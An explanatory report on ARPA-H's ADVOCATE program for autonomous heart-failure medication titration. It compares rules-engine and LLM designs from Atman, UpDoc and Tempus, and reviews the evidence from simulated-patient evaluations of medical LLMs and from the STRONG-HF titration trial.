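ARPA-H's award directory lists Atman's project as *Safety-First Autonomous Cardiovascular Care*. The subtitle describes the design as a hybrid of "deterministic" and "agentic" parts. Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input. In Atman's design, an LLM talks with patients by phone and chat and interprets their records. It then passes the facts to a rules engine, which makes every clinical decision using explicit rules.

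In the statement that Hodson published, Atman says the engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 pairings of a drug with a condition it treats, 6,900 titration profiles and over 100 question sequences for sorting symptoms by urgency. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks for reasons to exclude it. With each recommendation, it stores the logic, the supporting evidence and a hazard rating under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks.

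Heart failure has four core drug classes, so most of those 9,600 pairings must concern other conditions. Atman has not said how many of its rules apply to heart failure or how often cardiologists disagree with them. The totals reflect how much work the company has done, but a single wrong potassium limit among 9,000 criteria would affect every patient it applied to. Atman says that cardiologists, clients and regulators can review the rules, but it has not published them, named its LLM or reported how accurately the model extracts facts.

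ARPA-H also says that Atman's system adjusts its questions during the call to ask those most likely to be useful. Neither ARPA-H nor Atman explains whether the LLM or the engine picks the questions, which matters because the rules can't account for a symptom that nobody asks about.

### A phone call about dizziness

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and has an ejection fraction of 30%. She takes all four drug classes. Her ARNI, sacubitril–valsartan, comes in three strengths, and she is due to move from the middle one (49/51 mg twice a day) to the full dose of 97/103 mg. When the agent calls, she mentions that she has been a bit dizzy.

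The table shows how a system like Atman's might handle the call. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The agent asks when the dizziness comes on and whether Ruth has fainted or missed any pills | LLM |
| Extraction | Her answers become coded facts: lightheaded on standing, no fainting, no missed doses | LLM |
| Measurements | Home blood pressure averages 108/64; last week's blood test shows potassium of 4.7 mmol/L and a kidney filtration rate of 52, down slightly from 55 | Ordinary data connections, with the LLM reading doctors' notes |
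| Exclusions | A history of angioedema (swelling of the face and throat) or a current ACE inhibitor would rule out the drug; she has neither | Rules |
| Red flags | Fainting, chest pain, breathlessness at rest, systolic pressure below 90 or potassium above 5.5 would send the case to a clinician; none applies | Rules |
| Dose | Her blood pressure, potassium and kidney function allow an increase, but lightheadedness on standing means holding the dose for two weeks | Rules |
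| Reply | The agent explains the decision and arranges the next check | LLM |

In ADVOCATE, Stanford's supervisory agent would also check the output before it took effect.

All of Ruth's measurements favored the increase, and the symptom alone stopped it. That symptom reached the rules through the LLM. "Dizzy" can mean several things, and with identical measurements the engine could reach any of three decisions:

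| What Ruth experienced | Fact that the LLM should record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The room spins when she rolls over in bed | Spinning sensation, unrelated to standing | Raise the dose |
| She feels faint for a few seconds after getting up | Lightheaded on standing | Hold and check again in two weeks |
| She blacked out in the kitchen | Fainted | Escalate to a clinician |

If the LLM recorded the wrong fact, even a flawless engine would make the wrong decision. Raising the dose after a blackout could cause a fall. Leaving the dose unchanged because of an inner-ear problem would be less immediately dangerous, but if it happened at every call, Ruth would stay on half the dose that worked in the trials.

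### UpDoc's check before each action

UpDoc also separates conversation from clinical authority, but its rules seem to accept or reject proposed doses, whereas Atman's rules produce the dose. According to ARPA-H, a rules system built by clinicians validates every proposed action against approved protocols before the software carries it out. ARPA-H does not identify the component that proposes the dose, which could be an LLM or a second set of rules.

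UpDoc's existing product, FDA-cleared for adjusting insulin in type 2 diabetes, suggests a second set of rules. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" and a separate "Clinical Service". A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment method, and the software computes each instruction from those settings. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Shrestha, 2026), a regulatory consultancy's analysis of the FDA's documents and UpDoc's patents, concludes that the conversational layer probably turns speech into structured facts, which fixed logic then uses to calculate the dose.

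That method is harder to apply to heart failure. Insulin adjustment mostly involves one drug and one measurement that patients can take at home. A heart failure agent that can raise, lower or leave alone three drug classes and a diuretic has 3⁴ = 81 options at every check, not counting starting or switching drugs. Clinicians could write rules that choose among them, as Atman has done, or let an LLM propose an option and use rules to block dangerous proposals.

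Blocking is easier to build, but it doesn't catch two kinds of mistake. Suppose Ruth has no excess fluid, so the best response to her lightheadedness is to cut back her water pill and then raise the ARNI. If an LLM proposes holding the ARNI instead, the protocols would probably allow it, because holding is safe. The rules would also have nothing to check if the LLM proposed no action. Most patients in the CHAMP-HF registry went a year without a change in their drugs, and a system that only screens proposals could leave patients' drugs unchanged in the same way.

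UpDoc does not appear to have published its heart failure protocols or explained what each partner will do. Microsoft and OpenAI may supply the language model, since UpDoc was using GPT-4 through Microsoft's cloud in 2024, along with Google models. Even for the insulin product, Shrestha found that the public FDA record omits the model, its version, its standing instructions and the settings that control how much its output varies. It is also unclear whether the model acts only through conventional software or can operate some tools directly.

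### Tempus AI's continuous monitoring

Tempus is extending Olivia, an app that collects and organizes a patient's medical records. Its software would continuously track the health record and data from home devices, such as heart rate monitors, and start a deeper clinical analysis when it detects a meaningful change. The agent would then manage symptoms, medication, virtual rehabilitation and appointments, and add the results to the record.

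If Ruth's systolic pressure had fallen from 125 to 108 since her last dose increase, the software could detect the trend and contact her that day, before anyone called her. Running the expensive analysis only when something changes also reduces computing costs.

The drawback is that a change missed by the monitoring never gets the deeper analysis. If the first stage catches 90% of important changes and the second interprets 95% of those correctly, the system handles 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95) correctly. Making the first stage more sensitive would produce more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1% per patient per day, 1,000 patients would trigger about ten unnecessary analyses daily, which a computer could easily run but a nurse would soon tire of doing.

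Monitoring is also continuous only where the data is. A watch can record heart rate all day, but measuring potassium requires a blood draw. Ruth's potassium could be at a dangerous level for weeks while every home reading looked normal.

A system that reacts to change could also overlook stable patients on low doses, who make up much of the problem ADVOCATE is meant to solve. Another Tempus product, Tempus Next, could find them by searching records for gaps in recommended care. Tempus says it has screened more than 2.7 million cardiology patients, but that figure does not show whether those patients then got better treatment. The company will also draw on three FDA-cleared tools that look for signs of undiagnosed heart disease in electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). These are less relevant here because ADVOCATE's patients already have a diagnosis, and finding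 disease is a different task from choosing a dose.

Brandon Fornwalt, senior vice president of cardiology at Tempus, described the planned agent as a "fully autonomous member of the clinical team". The company did not explain in its announcement whether an LLM, a rules engine or some combination would choose the dose, or what could stop a bad dose. The "deeper clinical analysis" could involve any of these. Tempus may have told ARPA-H, but outsiders know less about this central part of its design than about the same part of either competitor's.

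### The argument for written rules

Atman's founders make the case most directly. Rahul Deo said in the statement Hodson published that a physician must be able to ask what the system checked and why, and whether it gives the same answer every time. Rahul Patel, the chief executive, argued that an LLM cannot be allowed to act autonomously on reasoning that nobody can examine. Both men have a commercial interest in the argument because they sell a rules engine, but it does not depend on their word.

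In Ruth's case, a reviewer could open the record and find the exact rule that held her dose. If cardiologists thought the two-week wait was too cautious, they could change that number without changing anything else. An LLM can also explain a dose, often convincingly, but its explanation isn't guaranteed to match the process that produced the dose.

Rules are also easier to test. If a dose decision depends on six facts and each can take ten values, there are one million combinations. A computer could run them all in minutes and list every one that leads to a dose increase, and clinicians could then check the list for inappropriate ones. An LLM that takes free conversation as input cannot be tested this way, because patients can describe the same symptom in endless ways and a small difference in wording may change the answer. Testing every combination of Atman's 9,000 criteria would also be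 impossible, but only a small number of them should affect any one drug.

The same property makes updates safer. When European cardiologists redefined reduced ejection fraction in August 2026, a developer with a rules engine could have edited the boundary, rerun the old test cases and seen exactly which decisions changed. Under the conditions UpDoc accepted for its insulin product, changes that the FDA approved in advance must keep the dosing logic deterministic, pass every automated test and cause no unit-conversion errors.

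### Wrong facts and missing rules

None of this protects patients from wrong inputs. Shrestha argues that when fixed logic calculates the dose, the main danger from the LLM is extracting or routing the wrong facts. For insulin, the examples include a misunderstood meal, a missed symptom of low blood sugar and a wrong unit. For heart failure, the LLM might record the dose on Ruth's prescription when she has been taking half of it, or miss a note about throat swelling ten years ago.

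Small error rates add up. If a dose decision uses five facts that come through the LLM, and the LLM gets each right 99% of the time, the chance that all five are right is about 95% (0.99⁵), so about one decision in 20 would use at least one wrong fact. Over six dose increases, the chance of at least one such decision is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). Many of these errors would be harmless, and some facts do not need an LLM. For example, laboratories usually send potassium results as coded data, which ordinary software can read. A careful design would read as many facts as possible with ordinary software and use the LLM only for what patients say and what doctors write in notes.

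The program's targets leave room for such failures. By the end of the second year, ARPA-H wants agents to select the relevant records in more than 95% of sampled cases and to process more than 97% of incoming record messages successfully. If a message with a new potassium result fails, the engine must detect that the result is missing and hold the dose. If it uses the previous result instead, it will apply its rules correctly but to outdated information.

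Shrestha recommends confirming facts with the patient, checking formats and units automatically, and escalating unclear answers. The agent could read back to Ruth, "You feel faint when you stand up, but you haven't passed out. Is that right?" This would catch many mistakes but make the call slightly longer. It would not help if Ruth had forgotten the blackout or did not want to mention it.

Rules also cover only situations that someone anticipated. Perhaps Ruth skips her water pill on Sundays because she does not want to leave church to use the bathroom, then takes two on Monday and feels faint. A good nurse would suggest taking Sunday's pill in the afternoon. An engine that records missed doses but has no rule about the reasons for them would probably hold the ARNI, and might hold it again two weeks later.

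When no rule fits, the engine can escalate the case. That is safe for the patient, but it uses the clinician time that ADVOCATE is trying to save. If a service calls 1,000 patients a week and escalates 10% of the calls, clinicians will have 100 cases to review, or 20 every working day. Developers can reduce that number by writing more rules, but the rules must not contradict one another.

### The case for letting the model reason

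In its solicitation, ARPA-H invites developers to give the model a larger role. The solicitation calls for agents that use generative AI's reasoning abilities to capture the nuances of a patient's condition and take actions such as adjusting treatment. ARPA-H also wants the agents to be trained further on clinicians' feedback. An LLM that chooses doses could learn from that feedback directly, whereas with a rules engine a person would have to turn each correction into a new rule.

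Researchers have already built a heart failure system in which an LLM recommends the doses. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant based on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The researchers used it in a pilot trial at an English hospital with patients who had newly diagnosed heart failure with reduced ejection fraction. At each visit, staff without medical training entered the patient's symptoms, blood pressure, heart rate, weight, laboratory results and current drugs. The software searched a library of heart failure guidelines and added the relevant passages to the model's instructions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. For each drug class, the model then recommended starting, adjusting or waiting, and used the guidelines to explain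 why.

The researchers constrained the model's reasoning with instructions that prohibited dose increases when blood pressure, heart rate or kidney function was below a set limit, or when potassium was high. Signs such as fainting or chest pain required holding the dose and alerting a clinician. Before the trial, cardiologists compared the model's recommendations with their own judgment on hundreds of real cases. When the design was at fault, they revised the instructions, the guideline search or the safety limits.

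For Ruth, such a model would take over the dose step in the table. It could connect her lightheadedness with the skipped pills without a rule for that situation, if someone had entered the detail. But a limit in a model's instructions is weaker than one in ordinary code, because an LLM may occasionally fail to follow its instructions, while code that blocks any dose increase when potassium is above 5.5 does so every time. Navarese and colleagues also had a cardiologist review every recommendation in real time and change or reject it if needed. ADVOCATE aims to remove that review for most decisions, so their design does not show that an LLM can safely choose doses on its own.

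Combining an LLM with fixed rules looks most promising. The LLM could consider the whole patient and propose a plan, while the rules could block any plan that breaks a safety limit and separately flag patients who have gone too long without a dose increase. UpDoc may be building the first half of this. ARPA-H told bidders that it did not require any particular formal method for safety.

The competition will not show which approach is better, because the companies also differ in their models, data and engineering. If Atman beats Tempus, the reason may be its rules or just a better speech system. The evaluator could learn more by recording, for each mistake, whether the agent misunderstood the patient, chose the wrong dose from correct facts, or explained a correct decision badly.

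## Tests with synthetic and simulated patients

ADVOCATE's first two down-selections will rest largely on tests with invented patients. In published tests of this kind, AI systems often match or beat doctors on written treatment plans, but they do much worse when members of the public have to describe the symptoms. Tests with invented patients also cannot show whether anyone's health would improve.

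### Scripts, actors and raters

With a synthetic patient, the agent only reads the record and proposes a treatment. It can also talk with a simulated patient, who is played by either an actor with a script or a second LLM instructed to act like a patient. Medical schools use actors in much the same way to test students in objective structured clinical examinations.

A script for Ruth, the 71-year-old with dizziness, might tell the actor to say she feels "a bit dizzy" and to mention only if asked that it happens when she stands up. Her artificial record would hold the potassium result and the drug list. The agent and a cardiologist would each talk with the actor, in random order, and write a plan. Specialists would then score both plans without knowing who wrote which.

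Blinded raters may still guess from a plan's style whether an LLM or a doctor wrote it. An LLM can produce a long plan with references in seconds, while a doctor has to type one out after each consultation. Raters may also reward thoroughness that would make no difference to the patient.

### AMIE against primary care doctors

Google has published the longest series of such tests, on a research system called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), patient actors rated AMIE's text consultations above those of primary care physicians on 24 of 26 measures, and specialists did so on 28 of 32. The specialists' ratings did not differ significantly on the other four, which matter more than most of the 28 for an agent that prescribes: avoiding inappropriate treatment, recommending suitable follow-up, escalating appropriately and not making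 things up.

The study closest to ADVOCATE's task, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), came a year later. Its 100 scenarios, 20 of them in cardiology, each followed a patient over three visits. Actors played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians. AMIE and the physicians could all consult 627 clinical guidelines. One part of AMIE talked with the patient while another searched the guidelines, drafted four plans and merged them. Ten blinded specialists rated the results, and some of their ratings appear below.

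| Share of cases with a favorable rating | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall, visit 1 | 88% | 74% |
| Treatment precise enough, visit 1 | 94% | 67% |
| Treatment appropriate, visit 2 | 85% | 71% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines, visit 3 | 93% | 81% |
| No inappropriate tests, visit 2 | 79% | 83% |

These are good results for a system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google has long since replaced. But the physicians were generalists working through a chat window, and ADVOCATE's agents have to match cardiologists. The specialists were also not satisfied with AMIE's treatment at the second visit in 15% of cases.

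Palepu and colleagues call AMIE's plans non-inferior, but they tested for differences and did not set a non-inferiority margin. In the last row of the table, AMIE scored 4 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Treating the two sets of ratings as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 15 points worse to 7 points better. A study of 100 scenarios can easily miss a gap that would matter to patients.

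The researchers also wrote 600 multiple-choice questions about drugs, based on US and British reference works. On the easier half, with the references available, AMIE answered 73.8% correctly and the physicians 67.4%. Newer models would probably do better, but the scores help explain why Atman and UpDoc want written rules applied to the model's output before a drug is prescribed.

### AMIE and cardiologists

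*Towards Democratization of Subspeciality Medical Expertise* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared AMIE with three general cardiologists on the test reports of 204 real patients from a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Blinded subspecialists preferred AMIE's answers in five of ten domains, including management, and rated the two equal in the other five. But they found clinically significant errors more often in AMIE's answers.

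About 65% of AMIE's errors involved unnecessary care, mostly extra tests, while 92% of the cardiologists' errors were omissions. An unnecessary dose increase can put a patient in the hospital, which is a more serious harm than the money wasted on an unnecessary heart scan. O'Sullivan and colleagues concluded that their results did not support using such a system autonomously.

By 2026, the researchers were testing AMIE as an assistant to cardiologists. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess 107 past cases with or without a newer version of AMIE, assigned at random. Subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. They preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%.

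The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a hallucination (an invented finding) that was likely clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. When one of them questioned a finding, AMIE withdrew it. In another case, a patient had received treatment between two scans that showed different ejection fractions. AMIE had no dates for the scans and concluded that one of the values must be wrong. A heart failure agent will see many such changes, because successful treatment often raises the ejection fraction. The agent may also have no cardiologist to correct it.

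In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), Google also tested a version of AMIE that questioned simulated patients but left all individual advice to a supervising physician. The supervisors preferred its work to that of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians under the same restriction. The comparison probably favors AMIE, since clinicians rarely question patients without advising them. The design also keeps the physician approval step that ADVOCATE is meant to remove.

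### Heart failure drugs for nearly everyone

Most early research on LLMs in heart failure tested answers to patients' questions, and the scores depended heavily on who judged them. According to the review *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, one team found 43 of 47 answers from ChatGPT-3.5 accurate, while another considered only 8 of 20 reliable.

*Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* (Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues, October 2026) examined drug decisions instead. The researchers used the records of 100 patients whom an Athens hospital had treated for acute heart failure with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. In May 2026, they entered each case into the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and a system that retrieves European guidelines. They asked which of the four drug classes to start in the hospital, and when, then compared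 the answers with the physicians' decisions.

The free version of ChatGPT matched the physicians' beta-blocker recommendations in 90% of cases. But the physicians recommended a beta-blocker for 91 of the 100 patients, so a program that always recommended one would have matched them in 91%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was −0.02 for ChatGPT, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

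The published agreement rates and kappas can be combined to calculate how many patients each system would have treated. The table gives the results for the three drug classes that need titration.

| Drug class | Physicians | ChatGPT (free) | Guideline system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARNI, ACE inhibitor or ARB | 80 | 98 | 95 |
| Beta-blocker | 91 | 99 | 94 |
| MRA | 72 | 93 | 94 |

ChatGPT would have given a beta-blocker to all nine patients from whom the physicians withheld one. It could evidently identify the drugs that the guidelines recommend, but it rarely recognized a reason to withhold one.

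The MRA row is the most worrying. MRAs raise potassium, and the patients' average potassium was 5.1 mmol/L, already above the usual limit for starting one. Yet the guideline system recommended an MRA for 94 of the 100 patients. Zakynthinos and colleagues found no independent link between potassium and the MRA recommendations of any of the four systems or of the physicians. A sample this small could miss a real link, and potassium may have fallen during the hospital stay. Still, an agent that starts MRAs in patients' homes would need to show a clear link between potassium and its recommendations.

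It's also possible that the physicians were too cautious, as many were in the CHAMP-HF registry. The study can't show whether they were, because it measured agreement and not how patients fared on each treatment. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate medical AI, objects to routinely treating clinicians' opinions as the correct answer, because agreement with clinicians can't reveal what clinicians don't know. ADVOCATE's first two tests have the same limitation, since they compare agents with cardiologists.

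Both versions of ChatGPT were labeled GPT-5.5 Instant, but they agreed with the physicians on SGLT2 inhibitors in 81% and 66% of cases. Hidden settings or chance variation could explain the gap. Either way, a good result for one configuration of a model may not hold for another. The paid version recommended starting an MRA on day four, compared with day two for the physicians, while the guideline system's timing did not differ significantly from the physicians'. These results do not cover the harder part of ADVOCATE's task, raising doses over months in patients at home.

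### The harm of doing nothing

The NOHARM benchmark counts both omissions and dangerous actions as errors. If it counted only dangerous actions, an agent that always left Ruth's dose unchanged would get a perfect score.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists, with ten in each of ten specialties, including cardiology. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated each one from 1 (taking the action could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed.

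The 20 main LLMs and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of these errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

The best system's rate is just inside ARPA-H's final limit for serious errors, though the two may count different things. NOHARM's grading is strict, because an action that an answer implies but does not state often counts as missing. But the researchers also added missing details to the cases, which may have made them easier. Every model performed worse when they changed details that should not have affected the recommendation, and an agent that talks with the same patient every week will often encounter irrelevant details.

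An LLM graded each answer by checking it against the list of rated actions. Its grades matched physicians' grades about as well as physicians' grades matched one another (kappas of 0.80 and 0.78). AI judges are far less consistent when they give overall scores. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites an experiment in which agreement among them was 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. ADVOCATE's evaluator could therefore use an LLM to check whether an agent ordered a potassium test, but should be wary of using one to score empathy.

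Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to 101 generalist physicians. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below many AI systems alone, partly because the physicians left out good suggestions from the model. Adding all of its suggestions to the physicians' own plans would have scored higher than either the physicians with access or the AI alone, so the physicians' plans and the model's suggestions each covered things the other missed.

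### When ordinary people describe the symptoms

All the cases so far came from professionals, who had already decided which facts to include. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, left that choice to 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They had to name the likely conditions and choose a response, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

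The models did well when they read the scenarios themselves, but much of that performance disappeared once a person was involved:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The LLM reads the full scenario | 95% |
| The LLM mentions it while talking with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| The participant names it in the final answer | Below 35% |

The control group's odds of naming relevant conditions were 1.76 times as high as the other group's. The two groups performed about equally in choosing what to do, and most people in both chose wrongly.

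The first drop in the table happened mainly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Wording also mattered. In The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Bean said that "very, very small words make very big differences." The article prints GPT-4o's replies to two participants who described the same brain hemorrhage. One reply recommended resting in a dark room, and the other recommended going to the emergency room.

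The second drop happened because participants had to pick the right suggestion from several and often didn't. This matters less for ADVOCATE, because its agent would choose the dose itself. The first drop is directly relevant to ADVOCATE. The agent would have the patient's medical record and could ask questions, which should help, but only if it asks the right questions.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people. They also varied too little, with either all ten or none choosing the right response in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario. How often they named a relevant condition in a given scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated the models and worked on the wrong problems.

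That is a reason for ADVOCATE's evaluator to use people in the second study, where ARPA-H has left the choice open. Actors are better than LLMs, but they still differ from typical patients because they have learned a script and know what is wrong with the person they are playing.

### Newer models still ask too little

The Oxford team collected its data in 2024, and current models are much stronger. Newer tests suggest that part of the problem remains. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on messages from patients. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so only about a third of the time, even with added instructions. They did better at spotting urgent cases but still missed about a quarter.

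A patient's family and friends can also mislead a model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, in which family or friends played down the patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation nearly twelvefold, usually toward less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise (the confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6), but the situation is common. If Ruth's husband told the agent that she had always been a bit unsteady, it might not ask whether she had fainted.

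The same test found that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of emergencies. Some of these errors may come from how the researchers asked the questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on 17 scenarios and found them 6.4 percentage points more accurate with messages in a patient's style than with exam-style questions. This is compatible with the Oxford result because a physician decided what each of those messages would reveal, while the Oxford participants decided for themselves.

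### What a script leaves out

Simulation is the best way to test rare emergencies. If dangerous throat swelling came up once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator would need about 500,000 real conversations to see it 50 times, but could write 50 such cases in a few days. Evaluators can also give every agent and every cardiologist exactly the same patients, which never happens in a clinic, and an agent's mistakes harm no one, even if they would have killed a real patient.

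A script can include a missed blood test or a blood pressure cuff that reads 15 points too high, but it can't show how often these problems occur in real patients. That frequency can determine whether an agent is good enough. For example, an agent might act correctly in 95% of cases with complete and accurate information and in 70% of cases with missing or inaccurate information. It would score 92.5% on a test in which one case in ten has a data problem, but would act correctly only 85% of the time if four in ten real patients had such problems.

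Most scripts also set the patient's later results in advance. In the AMIE study of repeated visits, the scenarios specified the test results and responses to treatment for each follow-up. If AMIE had doubled a dose that it should have cut, the next potassium result would not have changed. A titration test needs patients whose results respond to the agent's decisions. An evaluator could simulate such patients with a mathematical model of how potassium and blood pressure react to each drug, but the test would be only as accurate as the model.

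Adherence is even harder to simulate. Actors playing patients don't experience the dizziness or drug costs that can lead people to stop taking their pills. Only studies of real patients can show whether they take their drugs for months, get their blood drawn and stay out of the hospital.

### Empathy scores and patient benefit

The simulation studies didn't measure health outcomes, so they can't show that higher ratings for empathy or reasoning lead to better health. Higher-rated answers can also contain more mistakes, since subspecialists preferred AMIE's answers but found significant errors in them more often. In the Oxford study, a model's accuracy on medical licensing questions was largely unrelated to how well participants did when using it on the same topics.

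Ratings also depend on who gives them. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), which tested AMIE in a primary care clinic, clinicians rated AMIE's conversations somewhat more favorably than patients did.

Empathy could still help indirectly. Ruth might admit to skipping her water pill if the agent asked kindly, and knowing that could change her treatment. ADVOCATE's trials are unlikely to show whether empathy scores are related to hospital admissions, because at most three agents will reach the trials, which is too few to tell. But the evaluator could test much sooner whether patients disclose more to agents with higher empathy scores, by giving volunteers an embarrassing detail to hide, such as a week of missed pills, and counting how often each agent gets them to reveal it.

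## Randomized trials of dose adjustment, remote monitoring and AI care

Automating titration is worthwhile only if faster titration keeps patients alive or out of the hospital. STRONG-HF, a large randomized trial, suggests that it does, at least for people recently hospitalized with heart failure. The evidence that software can adjust doses remotely is much weaker. Trials of remote monitoring have had mixed results, and the most relevant trial of an automated dosing assistant had 32 patients, all with diabetes. ADVOCATE's own trials could supply better evidence, but they have little time to do so.

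### Rapid titration after a hospital stay

STRONG-HF ran from May 2018 to September 2022 at 87 hospitals in 14 countries, not including the US. *Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies* (Mebazaa, Davison and colleagues, 2022) reports its results. The researchers randomly assigned 1,078 patients to rapid dose increases or usual care. All were in the hospital with acute heart failure and were not yet on full doses of their drugs.

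In the rapid-titration group, doctors prescribed three drug classes before the patient went home: a beta-blocker, an MRA, and an ARNI or one of its older alternatives. They started at at least half the full dose and aimed to reach the full dose two weeks later. They examined the patients and tested their blood 1, 2, 3 and 6 weeks after randomization. Patients in the other group returned to the usual local follow-up.

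Much of the protocol consisted of rules that software could apply. Doctors did not raise the dose of an MRA or ARNI if systolic blood pressure was below 95, potassium was above 5.0 or the kidney filtration rate was below 30. They did not raise the dose of a beta-blocker if the heart rate was below 55 or systolic pressure below 95. If NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, had increased by more than 10% since before discharge, they considered giving more diuretic and keeping the beta-blocker dose the same. Doctors used their own judgment about when to lower a dose.

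By day 90, 36% of the rapid-titration group had reached full doses of all three classes, compared with 0.4% of the usual-care group, according to Pagnesi, Metra and colleagues (2023), in *Uptitrating Treatment After Heart Failure Hospitalization*. The usual-care figure is close to the 1% in the CHAMP-HF registry, so the comparison group resembled ordinary American patients in this respect. The main results were as follows:

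| Outcome | Rapid titration | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose of an ARNI, ACE inhibitor or ARB at day 90 | 55% | 2% |
| Full dose of a beta-blocker at day 90 | 49% | 4% |
| Full dose of an MRA at day 90 | 84% | 46% |
| Average number of clinic visits in 90 days | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Death or readmission for heart failure within 180 days | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Any adverse event within 90 days | 41% | 29% |
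| Serious adverse event within 90 days | 16% | 17% |

The difference in deaths and readmissions was 8.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 13.2). This means about 12 patients must receive the treatment to prevent one death or readmission (1 ÷ 0.081), with a range of 8 to 34 across the confidence interval.

That is a large benefit for drugs that are mostly generic, but patients in the rapid-titration group made 3.8 more clinic visits on average, so preventing one death or readmission took about 47 extra visits (12.3 patients × 3.8 visits). Few clinics have that much spare capacity, which is the best argument for automating some of the work.

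### How far to trust the result

The true benefit is probably smaller than 8.1 points. The researchers planned to enroll 1,800 patients, but the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping early because the difference was larger than expected. Trials stopped for this reason tend to overestimate the effect. The researchers had hoped to detect a fall from 20% to 14%, and a difference of around six points would still be worthwhile.

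The investigators also changed the main outcome partway through, from events within 90 days to events within 180, because there were fewer events than expected. The change is less of a concern because the difference between groups was 9.4 points among patients who enrolled after it.

Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, and local doctors decided whether a readmission was for heart failure. A doctor who believed in rapid titration could have attributed a borderline readmission to another cause. But the difference was still 7.1 points when Mebazaa and colleagues counted readmissions for any reason, which makes this bias a less likely explanation.

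Most of the benefit came from fewer readmissions. Deaths in the data from Pagnesi and colleagues total 39 in the rapid-titration group and 48 in the usual-care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was too small to determine whether rapid titration saves lives within six months.

The harms were those a cardiologist would predict. Doctors recorded low blood pressure in 27 patients in the rapid-titration group and 2 in the other group, high potassium in 18 and 0, and kidney impairment in 14 and 1. The gap is partly because doctors saw the rapid-titration group about five times as often and tested their blood each time. Serious adverse events were about equally common in the two groups, but a simple calculation from the published counts gives a confidence interval for the difference that runs from 5.4 percentage points fewer with rapid titration to 3.5 points more.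 The trial therefore does not rule out a modest increase in serious harm, even with doctors checking every patient in person.

### Higher doses or more visits

Patients in the rapid-titration group got more drugs and more attention, and the trial could not separate their effects. An agent would mainly need to get the doses right if the drugs caused the benefit, but it would need to reproduce a doctor's examination if the attention did.

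Most of the evidence suggests that the benefit came from the drugs rather than the closer follow-up. Mebazaa and colleagues cite four earlier randomized trials that offered closer follow-up after a hospital stay without a plan for rapid dose increases, and none reduced readmissions or deaths. In STRONG-HF, the gap between the groups widened mainly between day 90 and day 180, when the study team was no longer seeing either group. Patients in the rapid-titration group were also taking less diuretic by day 90, so extra diuretics do not explain why they did better.

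*Optimization of Evidence-Based Heart Failure Medications After an Acute Heart Failure Admission* (Cotter, Deniau and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the rapid-titration group, averaged each patient's doses as a percentage of the full dose. Each additional 10 percentage points was associated with an 11% lower risk of death or readmission. The higher doses may not explain all of this difference, because doctors could raise doses further in patients with higher blood pressure and less fluid, who were likely to do better anyway. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only for those they had measured.

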